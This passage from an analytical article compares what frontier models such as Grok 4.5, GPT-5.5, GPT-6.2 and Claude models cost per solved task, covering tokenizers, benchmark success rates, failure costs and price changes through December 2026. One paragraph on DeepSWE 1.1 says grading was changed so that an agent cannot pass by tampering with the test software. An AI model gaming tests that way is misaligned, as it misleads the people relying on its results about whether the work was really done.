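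None of these studies included Grok 4.5, but the same problem applies to it. Artificial Analysis counted 1.9 million tokens per task for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 in Codex, so some of the difference could come from the harnesses. A customer who runs Grok 4.5 in Cursor or Copilot might not get the same saving.

Further trimming is possible but risky. Agents in the study by Park and colleagues later referred to only 27% of the text their tools had returned. The researchers cut costs by up to 35%, with little loss of accuracy, through changes that included removing unneeded context and combining tool calls. But Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38.4% of tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

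### Tokenizers

Each company's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, has its own vocabulary, so the same text can become a different number of tokens. Playcode, an app-building service that offers many companies' models, compared the counts for 16 samples of text and code in July and September 2026. It used Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's counting services and OpenAI's published tokenizer, and checked the Claude and GPT counts against real bills. The table shows the counts relative to GPT models, which are set at 1.00. The Claude column applies to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and later models that Playcode tested.

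| Text | Grok 4.5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Web page (HTML) | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Python | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| JavaScript | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Rust | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| TypeScript | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Chinese prose | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| Typical coding request | 1.03 | 1.50 |

One TypeScript file of 2,888 characters became 1,178 tokens on Claude, about 680 on GPT and about 715 on Grok 4.5. As uncached input, it would cost 0.59 cents on Opus 4.8 and 0.14 cents on Grok 4.5. Opus 4.8's list price per token is 2.5 times Grok 4.5's, but the file would cost 4.1 times as much on Opus 4.8 because Claude splits it into more tokens.

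Anthropic introduced the new tokenizer with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It said the tokenizer improves how the model processes text, but could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same input. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports 32% to 45% more tokens in its customers' traffic, for output as well as input. It also cites *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026), which reports 46% more tokens for system prompts, the standing instructions sent to a model.

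The tokenizer accounts for part of Grok 4.5's apparent efficiency. If output splits into tokens the way Playcode's typical request does, 67,020 Claude tokens contain as much text as 46,000 Grok tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at max effort used 4.2 times as many tokens as Grok 4.5 but would have written only 2.9 times as much text. On CursorBench at the default setting, the ratio would fall from 1.7 to 1.2, so the tokenizer would account for most of the difference in tokens.

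A customer saves money either way, because the provider bills by the token. With equal token counts, the agent job priced earlier cost $1.90 on Opus 4.8, $0.83 on Grok 4.5 and $0.76 on Claude Sonnet 5. With equal text, it would cost about $2.77 on Opus 4.8 and about $1.11 on Sonnet 5, a third more than Grok 4.5's $0.83.

Grok 4.5's tokenizer and OpenAI's produce token counts that differ by only 3% on a typical request, which is too little to explain the larger differences in token use. The length of the reasoning can make a far larger difference, even between models with the same tokenizer. When Playcode asked several models to draw a laptop at their highest effort settings, Claude Fable 5 generated 42,560 output tokens and its successor, Fable 5.1, generated 99,072. Both models have the same list price per output token.

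## Is Grok 4.5 still cheaper when failures and errors are counted?

On token bills alone, Grok 4.5 cost less per solved coding task than GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Failures also take up people's time, and when that is counted, whether Grok 4.5 is still cheaper depends on which test's success rates are used. In one illustrative calculation, Grok 4.5 is cheaper than Fable 5 if a failure costs less than about $27 of someone's time, but cheaper than GPT-5.5 only if it costs less than about $7. In Artificial Analysis' August coding results, however, GPT-5.5 cost more and failed more often than Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 was the cheaper of the two whatever a failure cost.

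### The formula

If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a model needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success:

**cost per solved task = c / p**

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this quantity for a single problem and assumes that attempts are independent. If a model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite.

All but one of those 1/p attempts fail, which makes (1 − p)/p failures for every success. If each failure costs H in human time, to notice it, work out what went wrong and start again, then:

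**full cost per solved task = c / p + H × (1 − p) / p**

In the first section's example, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $1.12 per solved task, and one that succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.00. If each failure also costs $10 of someone's time, the costs per solved task rise to $11.12 and $2.11.

The average cost c has to include failed attempts, which tend to cost more than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. A cost calculated only from successful runs would therefore be too low, even after dividing by the success rate.

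### What the independence assumption hides

The formula uses the same chance of success for every attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so those left after a failed attempt are mostly the hard ones.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula puts the cost at 2c per solved task. But an easy task takes 1.1 attempts on average and a hard one takes 10, so finishing all of them would cost about 5.6c per task.

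Huang also calculated the effect from recorded runs of GPT-5 on 500 coding tasks. One attempt per task solved 59.7% of them. Four attempts would have solved 97% if the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, but they solved 70.0%. The cost per solved task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each extra task solved by the fourth attempt cost $10.14.

GPT-5.6 Sol also fails repeatedly on the same tasks. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports four attempts at each of 480 professional tasks. Sol passed 28% of the tasks on all four attempts and failed 51% on all four, and its average success rate was 37.7%. If every attempt had an independent 37.7% chance of success, Sol would have failed only about 15% of the tasks all four times.

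So c/p is a good measure of what a company spends per success when it tries each task once, but not of the cost of getting one particular difficult task done. After a failure, switching models may help more than trying again. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5, Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 33 tasks to a good standard. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and between them the models solved 55.

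### How often does Grok 4.5 succeed?

DeepSWE, a test by the company Datacurve, gives two quite different answers. Datacurve wrote its 113 long software engineering tasks from scratch so that models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, hand-written checks test how the finished software behaves, not whether it matches one particular solution. Each model attempts every task four times, and running out of time counts as a failure.

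SpaceXAI's launch charts include two versions of the test. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 in the makers' own harnesses, and Datacurve ran version 1.1 in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, own harness | DeepSWE 1.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 66.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 55.8% | 59% |

The three rivals gained three or four points, while Grok 4.5 lost nine. The tasks were the same, but Datacurve had changed how it graded them. As DeepSWE (2026) explains, an agent now has to commit its changes (record them in the project's history). The grader copies only those changes into a clean environment and runs the tests there, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. Datacurve also removed some unreliable tests and fixed problems with outside software the tasks depend on.

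These changes probably don't explain most of Grok 4.5's drop. Datacurve ran ten other combinations of model and effort setting on both versions in the same harness. None fell by more than four points, and on average they rose by about one. The harness is the more likely cause. Grok 4.5 may depend on features of Grok Build that mini-SWE-agent lacks. If so, a customer who runs it elsewhere should expect a score closer to 53% than 62%.

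Other tests rank the models differently. On Mercor's software engineering test, APEX-SWE, Grok 4.5 came second to Fable 5, scoring 51.2% against Sol's 39.7%. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, law and consulting, Grok 4.5 scored 34.2%, behind Fable 5 at 43.3%, GPT-5.5 at 38.5% and Sol at 37.7%. Its weakest area was corporate law, where it fully passed only 25.4% of the tasks but earned 52.2% of the available marks. Many of the tasks it failed were therefore partly done, and a lawyer could perhaps finish them.

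By Mercor's figures, Grok 4.5 used about 3.2 million tokens on APEX-Agents for each task it passed, the same as Fable 5 and slightly fewer than Opus 4.8 at 3.3 million. Sol used 2.0 million. The claim that Grok 4.5 uses half as many tokens therefore doesn't hold per success on this test, even against Anthropic's models. But because Grok 4.5's prices were lower, a success with the token mix of the standard agent job priced earlier would still have cost about 5% more on Sol than on Grok 4.5 at launch, and about 50% more after SpaceXAI cut its cached rate.

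### Errors that nobody notices

The formula also works only if someone recognizes each failure. An "I don't know" response costs little more than the price of its tokens, but a confident wrong answer can do damage long after the job is finished.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measures factual errors with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that models may decline to answer. Grok 4.5 got 52% of them right, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%.

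Artificial Analysis' announcement doesn't define the 54% rate, but the published scores closely fit one definition: wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. The rate doesn't mean that 54% of the model's answers were false. Under that definition, 100 questions would go roughly as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
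| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

When Grok 4.5 gives an answer, it is wrong about a third of the time, almost exactly as often as Grok 4.3. But it answers far more questions, so a user who asks 100 questions gets 17 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The Decoder's summary was that the model knows more but is also more confident when it is wrong. This is probably an improvement for work that people check anyway, but it may not be for an unattended agent, which could act on the additional errors.

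In coding, a similar problem arises when software passes its tests but is badly written. Ehrenberg's benchmark scores both test results and code quality. Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 62.1% of tasks, but it passed and also met the quality standard on only 34.7%. Its output cost $1.80 per attempt, or $2.90 per solution that passed the tests and $5.19 per solution that also met the quality standard. The benchmark doesn't list Grok 4.5.

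### When does a cheaper attempt stop being worth it?

The calculation below is only illustrative, because it combines costs from the Coding Agent Index with success rates from DeepSWE 1.1.

At $2.49 per attempt and 53% success, Grok 4.5 costs $4.70 in tokens per solved task and fails 0.89 times for every success. Fable 5, at $11.80 and 70%, costs $16.86 and fails 0.43 times. Grok 4.5 saves $12.16 but causes 0.46 more failures, so the two cost the same when:

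**H = $12.16 / 0.46 = about $27**

The table repeats this for the other rivals. The last column sets H at $17, the figure PitchBook uses for about ten minutes of a worker's time.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per solved task | Grok 4.5 is cheaper until a failure costs | Full cost at $17 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2.49 | 53% | $4.70 | – | $19.77 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | $5.07 | 67% | $7.57 | $7 | $15.94 |
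| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $7.08 | 72.7% | $9.74 | $10 | $16.12 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | $11.80 | 70% | $16.86 | $27 | $24.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | $7.72 | 59% | $13.08 | $44 | $24.90 |

If each failure costs $17, Grok 4.5 is cheaper than Anthropic's models but more expensive than OpenAI's. It is cheaper than GPT-5.5 only if a failure costs less than about four minutes of paid work. The cost for Opus 4.8 is from August, and OpenAI measured Sol's success rate itself.

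The thresholds depend heavily on the success rates. The threshold against Fable 5 rises from $27 to about $138 with the DeepSWE 1.0 scores, which come from the makers' own harnesses, as the costs do. Artificial Analysis' stricter August results include both scores and costs for the same runs. If those scores are treated as success rates, Fable 5 becomes cheaper only when a failure costs more than about $195. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never become cheaper, because at their highest settings they scored lower than Grok 4.5 and cost more.

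Grok 4.5 was more expensive per attempt than GPT-5.6 Luna but more reliable. In August, Luna cost 93 cents less per attempt and scored seven points lower, so it was cheaper overall for anyone whose failures cost less than about $6 each. At Luna's reduced prices, that threshold would be between $12 and $17, depending on which cached rate the customer pays for Grok 4.5.

A better calculation would take both the cost per attempt and the share of tasks solved from DeepSWE 1.1. In June, DeepSWE listed average costs of $7.23 per attempt for GPT-5.5, $13.22 for Opus 4.8 and $21.63 for Fable 5, all well above their costs on the Coding Agent Index. It had no figure for Grok 4.5, which wasn't out yet. Grok 4.5 would match GPT-5.5's token cost per solved task at $5.72 per attempt in that harness. If its cost rose from the Coding Agent Index to DeepSWE in the same proportion as the other models' costs,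 it would be between $3.55 and $4.56 per attempt.

### PitchBook's case for Opus 4.8

Contrary to most press coverage, PitchBook argues in a July note that Opus 4.8 is the best value at a fixed level of quality, finishing a typical business task for about $2.56. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the lowest prices in the comparison, but finishing the same task with it costs $5.83.

PitchBook uses the formula above with a cost of $17 per failure. It assumes that Opus 4.8 costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while Muse Spark costs 13 cents and succeeds 75% of the time. Failures account for $1.89 of the $2.56 for Opus 4.8, and tokens for the other 67 cents. PitchBook is right that when mistakes are expensive, a few percentage points of reliability can be worth more than a large discount.

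However, PitchBook based this ranking on assumed rather than measured success rates, and it set no rate for Grok 4.5 in this comparison. At 19 cents per attempt, Grok 4.5 would cost $2.10 per task with failures counted if it succeeded as often as Opus 4.8, and $5.92 if it succeeded 75% of the time. The two models would cost the same if Grok 4.5 succeeded 87.9% of the time, so Grok 4.5 would be more expensive only if its success rate were more than about two points below Opus 4.8's.

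PitchBook says it would revise its analysis if independent tests showed cheap models scoring within two points of expensive ones. Grok 4.5 meets that condition for coding on the August Coding Agent Index, where it outscored Opus 4.8 even with Opus at max effort. But DeepSWE 1.1 supports PitchBook's analysis, because Opus 4.8 scored six points higher than Grok 4.5.

Even with a six-point gap, the assumption of equal token use favors Opus 4.8. With PitchBook's token counts and an 84% success rate for Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 becomes cheaper once a failure costs $5.52. With measured costs and success rates, that threshold is $44, as shown in the table above. PitchBook also argues that retries make cheap models look better than they are, because a model that misreads a task will probably misread it again. This is true of expensive models too, as Sol's results show.

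PitchBook calls Grok 4.5 the best value "on paper". It mainly objects to SpaceXAI as a supplier, since the AI business loses more than $6 billion a year by PitchBook's estimate and has no established product through which companies deploy agents. These may be good reasons not to depend on Grok 4.5, but they don't raise the cost of a task. The note also describes a mid-July "refresh" with computer use and a live feed from X and Starlink, but the SpaceXAI post it cites is dated 8 July and mentions neither feature.

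Artificial Analysis found that no other model scored higher for the same cost or less on any of the three agent tests in its Intelligence Index. Grok 4.5 had the top score on simulated bank customer service, with 33% to GPT-5.5's 31%. On office work it was rated 1543 and Opus 4.8 was rated 1600, which on the usual Elo scale means that graders would prefer Opus 4.8's work about 58% of the time. The Decoder argued that at such low prices the gaps in benchmark scores may not matter much, provided that the results hold up in practice. That is reasonable for drafts and other work where a failure costs a few dollars. But Grok 4.5 failed about two-thirds of its attempts on the bank customer service test, and at that rate handling failures can easily cost more than the tokens.

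### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Researchers have repeatedly found that models with low list prices can cost more per task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues' *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) with showing that listed and actual prices can differ. In the software analysis experiments mentioned earlier, GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but made the most model calls, averaging 78 per task, and took 144 minutes. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 56 calls and took 47 minutes.

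SpaceXAI's older coding model, grok-build-0.1, has lower token prices than GPT-5.5 but cost more per solved task on DeepSWE. Amplifying lists it at about $1 for input and $2 for output, a fifth and a fifteenth of GPT-5.5's prices. On the first version of DeepSWE, in the common harness, grok-build-0.1 cost $6.60 per attempt and GPT-5.5 cost $6.61. But grok-build-0.1 solved 13% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 70%, so each solved task cost about $51 with grok-build-0.1 and $9 with GPT-5.5.

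Newer models with lower token prices can still cost more per task. On version 4.0 of CursorBench, Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 at high effort scored 43.9% and cost $4.69 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 43.7% and cost $1.17. Yet Amplifying lists Opus 5.5's input tokens at twice the price of Grok 4.7's, and its output tokens at more than three times the price. Opus 5.5 took 28 steps and Grok 4.7 took 71.

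Whether a model with lower token prices is cheaper overall depends on the difficulty of the work. Erol and colleagues calculated the average cost of a correct answer when a human expert is available as a fallback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model with higher token prices. On two-digit addition, GPT-4o mini was about 20 times cheaper than o3-mini.

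Several studies find that cheap models still cost less when failures are counted. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that a task solved in all three attempts cost $0.58 with GLM-5-Turbo and $2.06 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together AI, which sells access to open models, found that two attempts with DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 70.1% of DeepSWE for about $0.20, while one attempt with Luna solved 67.2% for $0.61. Making two attempts works only if something can reliably pick out the successful one.

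Even a little human time spent on failures can reverse such results. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the least accurate of four setups was the cheapest, at $0.16 per solved task with 65.7% success. The most accurate setup cost $0.68 per solved task with 76.7% success. By the formula above, the more accurate setup becomes cheaper once each failure costs $2.39, which is less than two minutes of human time at PitchBook's rate.

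### Two developers' experience

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) had each model build the same chat application and graded the code by hand. Grok 4.5 scored 87 out of 100 for about $5.10, and Opus 4.8 scored 95 for about $6.40, a much smaller price gap than in the larger tests. Grok 4.5's application passed its own 28 tests but sent every user message to the chat model twice, which wasted tokens on each turn. *LLM Benchmarks* estimates that choosing a weaker model to save $6 can lead to $60 to $100 of repair work, but that estimate is for models a tier below Grok 4.5.

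In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, Osmani was more positive and praised the model's speed and coding. He uses it for "fast, cost-sensitive, lower-stakes work", where a failed attempt matters little.

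## Is Grok 4.5 still cheaper than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models?

Grok 4.5 is still cheaper, but only for some kinds of work. In December 2026, the standard agent job priced earlier cost $0.83 on Grok 4.5 and about $0.58 on either OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens. Grok 4.5 was still cheaper than both companies' top models, and cheaper than Sol and Sonnet for short requests with a lot of output. SpaceXAI's newer models, Grok 4.6 and 4.7, kept the advertised prices of $2 and $6, but cached input costs more on them, and Grok 4.7 uses far more tokens per task.

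### Price changes from July to December

OpenAI was the first to cut prices. On 30 July, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and lowered Terra to $2 for input and $12 for output. That made the standard job slightly cheaper on Terra, at about $0.79, than on Grok 4.5. Terra had also scored a point higher than Grok 4.5 on both of Artificial Analysis' indexes in July. On 21 August, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol to a promotional rate of $4 for input and $20 for output. *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 21 November as the earliest end date for the promotion.

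Most later changes came with new models. The table shows the rates in dollars per million tokens. The GPT-6 rates come from OpenAI's price list in late September, the GPT-6.2 rates from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), and the Claude rates from Anthropic's online price list on 1 December.

| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
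|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
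| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| by 1 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| by 1 December | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| by 1 December | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| by 1 December | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

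GPT-6.1 Sol, which came between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, already had the lower cached rate of $0.10.

For agents, the cuts to cached input prices matter more than the cuts to advertised prices. Anthropic used to discount cached input by 90%. The discount is now 95% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 97.5% on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.1 had the same input and output rates as Fable 5, but its cached rate fell from $1.00 to $0.25, which alone lowered the cost of the standard job from $3.80 to $2.45. Anthropic then cut every rate by a fifth for Fable 5.2, which lowered the job's cost to $1.96.

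SpaceXAI, by contrast, raised its rate for cached input from $0.30 to $0.50 with Grok 4.6 (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026) and kept that rate for Grok 4.7. The standard job therefore costs 43% more on Grok 4.7 than on Grok 4.5, although the two advertised prices are identical. Cached input on Grok 4.7 even costs more than on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

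Grok 4.5 is still on sale. It was on SpaceXAI's price list in October, and on 2 December Artificial Analysis listed it as available from one provider at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis also gives a combined price of $1.21 per million tokens for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% fresh input and 10% output, which implies that cached input still costs $0.30. It labels the model "deprecated" and now tests it less often, but the label is its own and doesn't mean that SpaceXAI has set a withdrawal date. Customers who need their data processed in the United States may have to upgrade, since SpaceXAI's American endpoint served only Grok 4.6 and 4.7 in October, at a 10% premium.

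### The standard job at December prices

The job has 100,000 tokens of new input, 1.8 million of cached input and 15,000 of output.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.60 | $2.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.00 | $0.36 | $0.60 | $1.96 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.20 | $0.90 | $0.09 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.50 | $0.36 | $0.30 | $1.16 |
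| Grok 4.5 | $0.20 | $0.54 | $0.09 | $0.83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.25 | $0.36 | $0.15 | $0.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.04 |

The GPT-6.2 totals assume that OpenAI still charges 1.25 times the input rate for cache writes, as it did for GPT-6.

These totals are based on equal token use, but models use different numbers of tokens on real tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 could use 43% more tokens than Grok 4.5, in the same mix, before they cost more. To match Grok 4.5's cost, Opus 5.5 would have to use 28% fewer tokens than Grok 4.5, and Fable 5.2 58% fewer.

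Sonnet 5.5's tokenizer could eliminate its cost advantage over Grok 4.5. If it splits text the way Sonnet 5's does, the same text becomes about 45% more tokens than on Grok 4.5, and the job costs about $0.84. Sol's cost advantage is more likely to hold, because OpenAI's tokenizer produced slightly fewer tokens than Grok 4.5's in Playcode's tests.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the length of the run. With new input and output held constant, Grok 4.5 is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol if the job uses less than about 550,000 tokens of cached input. Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper than Grok 4.7 at about 1.7 million tokens, just below what the standard job uses, and cheaper than Grok 4.5 at about 5.1 million.

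SpaceXAI still has a price advantage on short requests with long answers, because its $6 output rate is the lowest in the table except for the small models' rates. The request from the first section, which is mostly reasoning, costs 2.1 cents on Grok 4.5 and 3.4 cents on either GPT-6.2 Sol or Sonnet 5.5.

Very long prompts can now cost more on Grok than on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most expensive general model. The late request priced earlier, with about 250,000 input tokens, costs 13.9 cents on Fable 5.2. Because of SpaceXAI's surcharge, it still costs 17.9 cents on Grok 4.5, and it costs 27.7 cents on Grok 4.7.

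Grok 4.5 is now even less competitive on price for batch work. Summarizing the 1,000 documents from the July comparison still costs $23 on Grok 4.5. With Anthropic's batch discount, it costs $12.50 on Sonnet 5.5, or 63 cents on Haiku 5.5 if the small model is good enough.

### Do Grok 4.6 and 4.7 use more tokens?

Grok 4.7 clearly uses more tokens per task than Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.6 probably does too. On 12 August, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6's cost at $0.84 per task on its Intelligence Index, compared with $0.31 for Grok 4.5 in July. Prices can't explain the increase, because Grok 4.5's cached input still cost $0.50 when the firm published its July figure, so all three of its rates matched Grok 4.6's. A change to the test may explain some of it. Grok 4.5's score had risen from 54 to 56 in the meantime without a new version of the model, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also gained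 two points each, so the firm had evidently adjusted something.

On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, Grok 4.6 still used only a quarter as many input tokens as Anthropic's model of the time, Claude Opus 5 at max effort. It took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored higher on that test and led the Intelligence Index by 63 to 61.

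The increase is easier to isolate for Grok 4.7. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis' figures from a single version of the index, on which Grok 4.7 generated about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6. At the default setting, Grok 4.6 cost $1.86 per task and Grok 4.7 cost about 47% more, or roughly $2.73. The two models have identical rates, so the whole difference comes from token use. At the top setting, extra high, Grok 4.7 cost $3.74 per task.

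SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes changes that would have this effect. The company started from a larger base model and trained it for longer on tasks that take many hours, and it says the model "works longer on difficult tasks" and checks its work more carefully. SpaceXAI advertises the model as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", but the text of the announcement includes no claim about halving token use. The price claim was fair for input compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $4 for input and $20 for output, and Grok 4.7's output price was less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol with the same input price as Grok 4.7.

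Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1 at extra high effort, using 90,268 output tokens and 110 steps per task at a cost of $10.19. On version 3.2, Grok 4.5 at high effort used 19,521 output tokens and 33 steps per task and cost $1.51. Newer versions of the benchmark contain longer tasks, so the change of model explains only part of the difference. Output tokens again make up very little of the cost, at 54 cents of the $10.19.

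The extra tokens seem to make the newer models more reliable. On DeepSWE 1.1, Grok 4.6 solved 65.2% of the tasks and Grok 4.7 solved 71.0% at high effort, up from 53% for Grok 4.5. If each failure costs $17 of someone's time, as in the earlier calculation, Grok 4.7 could cost up to $9.10 per attempt, 3.7 times Grok 4.5's $2.49, without costing more per solved task. The two increases on the Intelligence Index, 2.7-fold and then 47%, combine to about fourfold, though changes in the test inflate the first. So a company with failures that expensive may pay about the same per solved task for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.5. If a failed attempt costs little, Grok 4.5 is probably the better buy.

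### Measured costs against current rivals

Figures for cost per task go out of date quickly because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index on 4 September and version 4.3 three days later. According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, version 4.3 replaced the simulated bank customer service test with one on automating business software and moved to a much harder edition of Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.5 scores 81.6% on the July edition and 10.6% on the new one.

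Grok 4.6's score and cost per task changed sharply between versions of the index. In August, it scored 61 at $0.84 per task. On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives it a score of 31 and a cost of $4.68 per task at extra high effort. Most of the drop in score comes from the harder test, but Grok 4.6 has also fallen behind comparable models, whose median score on the later version is 41.

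In Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, Grok 4.7 scored 35 points at both high and extra high effort and 31 at low, so the top setting brought no measurable improvement. At low effort, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6 at extra high and finished a task in 10.3 minutes instead of 12.4.

The firm doesn't list a current index score or cost per task for Grok 4.5, only results on individual tests. Those results put the model well behind its rivals. It has a rating of 1276 on AA-Briefcase, while SpaceXAI's own chart shows 1487 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1678 for Fable 5.1. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Sol's work to Grok 4.5's about 77% of the time.

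On the harder Terminal-Bench, SpaceXAI reports 38.0% for Grok 4.7, 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for Fable 5.1. If every attempt used as many tokens as the standard job, a solved task would cost $7.83 with Grok 4.5, $4.23 with Fable 5.1, $4.08 with Sol at its promotional price and $3.13 with Grok 4.7. These figures are rough, because the scores come from different testers and Grok 4.7 would in practice use more tokens than Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 would have to use about half as many tokens as Sol or Fable 5.1 to match their cost per solved task.

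The most direct measurement of a current rival is Cursor's comparison, mentioned in the previous section, of Grok 4.7 at high effort with Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort. They scored almost the same, but Grok 4.7 cost four times as much. At equal token use, the standard job costs $1.19 on one model and $1.16 on the other, so nearly all of the difference in cost must come from the number and type of tokens. In July, SpaceXAI had claimed an advantage of this kind over Anthropic's Opus, but by the autumn Anthropic had the advantage on Cursor's test.

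The available cost figures for GPT-6.2 mostly come from OpenAI. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same input and output prices, and the standard job is 18% more expensive on Astra, so a cost gap that large would have to come from token use. Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which another model had stepped in. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. This claim is more plausible because Sol's prices are a quarter of Astra's.

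OpenAI now advertises token efficiency much as SpaceXAI did in July. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens.

A very small test supports this only in part. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had the models draw a pelican on a bicycle and listed the cost of each drawing. At high effort, the drawing cost 11.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.4 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Dividing by each model's output price gives about 2,900 tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3,700 for GPT-6 Astra. At max effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used more tokens than GPT-6 Astra, roughly 22,000 compared with 12,600. GPT-6.2 Sol's drawing cost 2.4 cents at high effort and 13.7 cents at max. One drawing per setting is weak evidence about agent work, but this is another case where the effort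 setting mattered more than the choice of model.

### Why did prices fall?

OpenAI's explanation is efficiency. When it announced the July cuts, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips, and that this had helped to reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Experiments that Sol designed and ran had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these are separate gains, they multiply to a reduction of about 30% in the cost of a token:

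**0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70**

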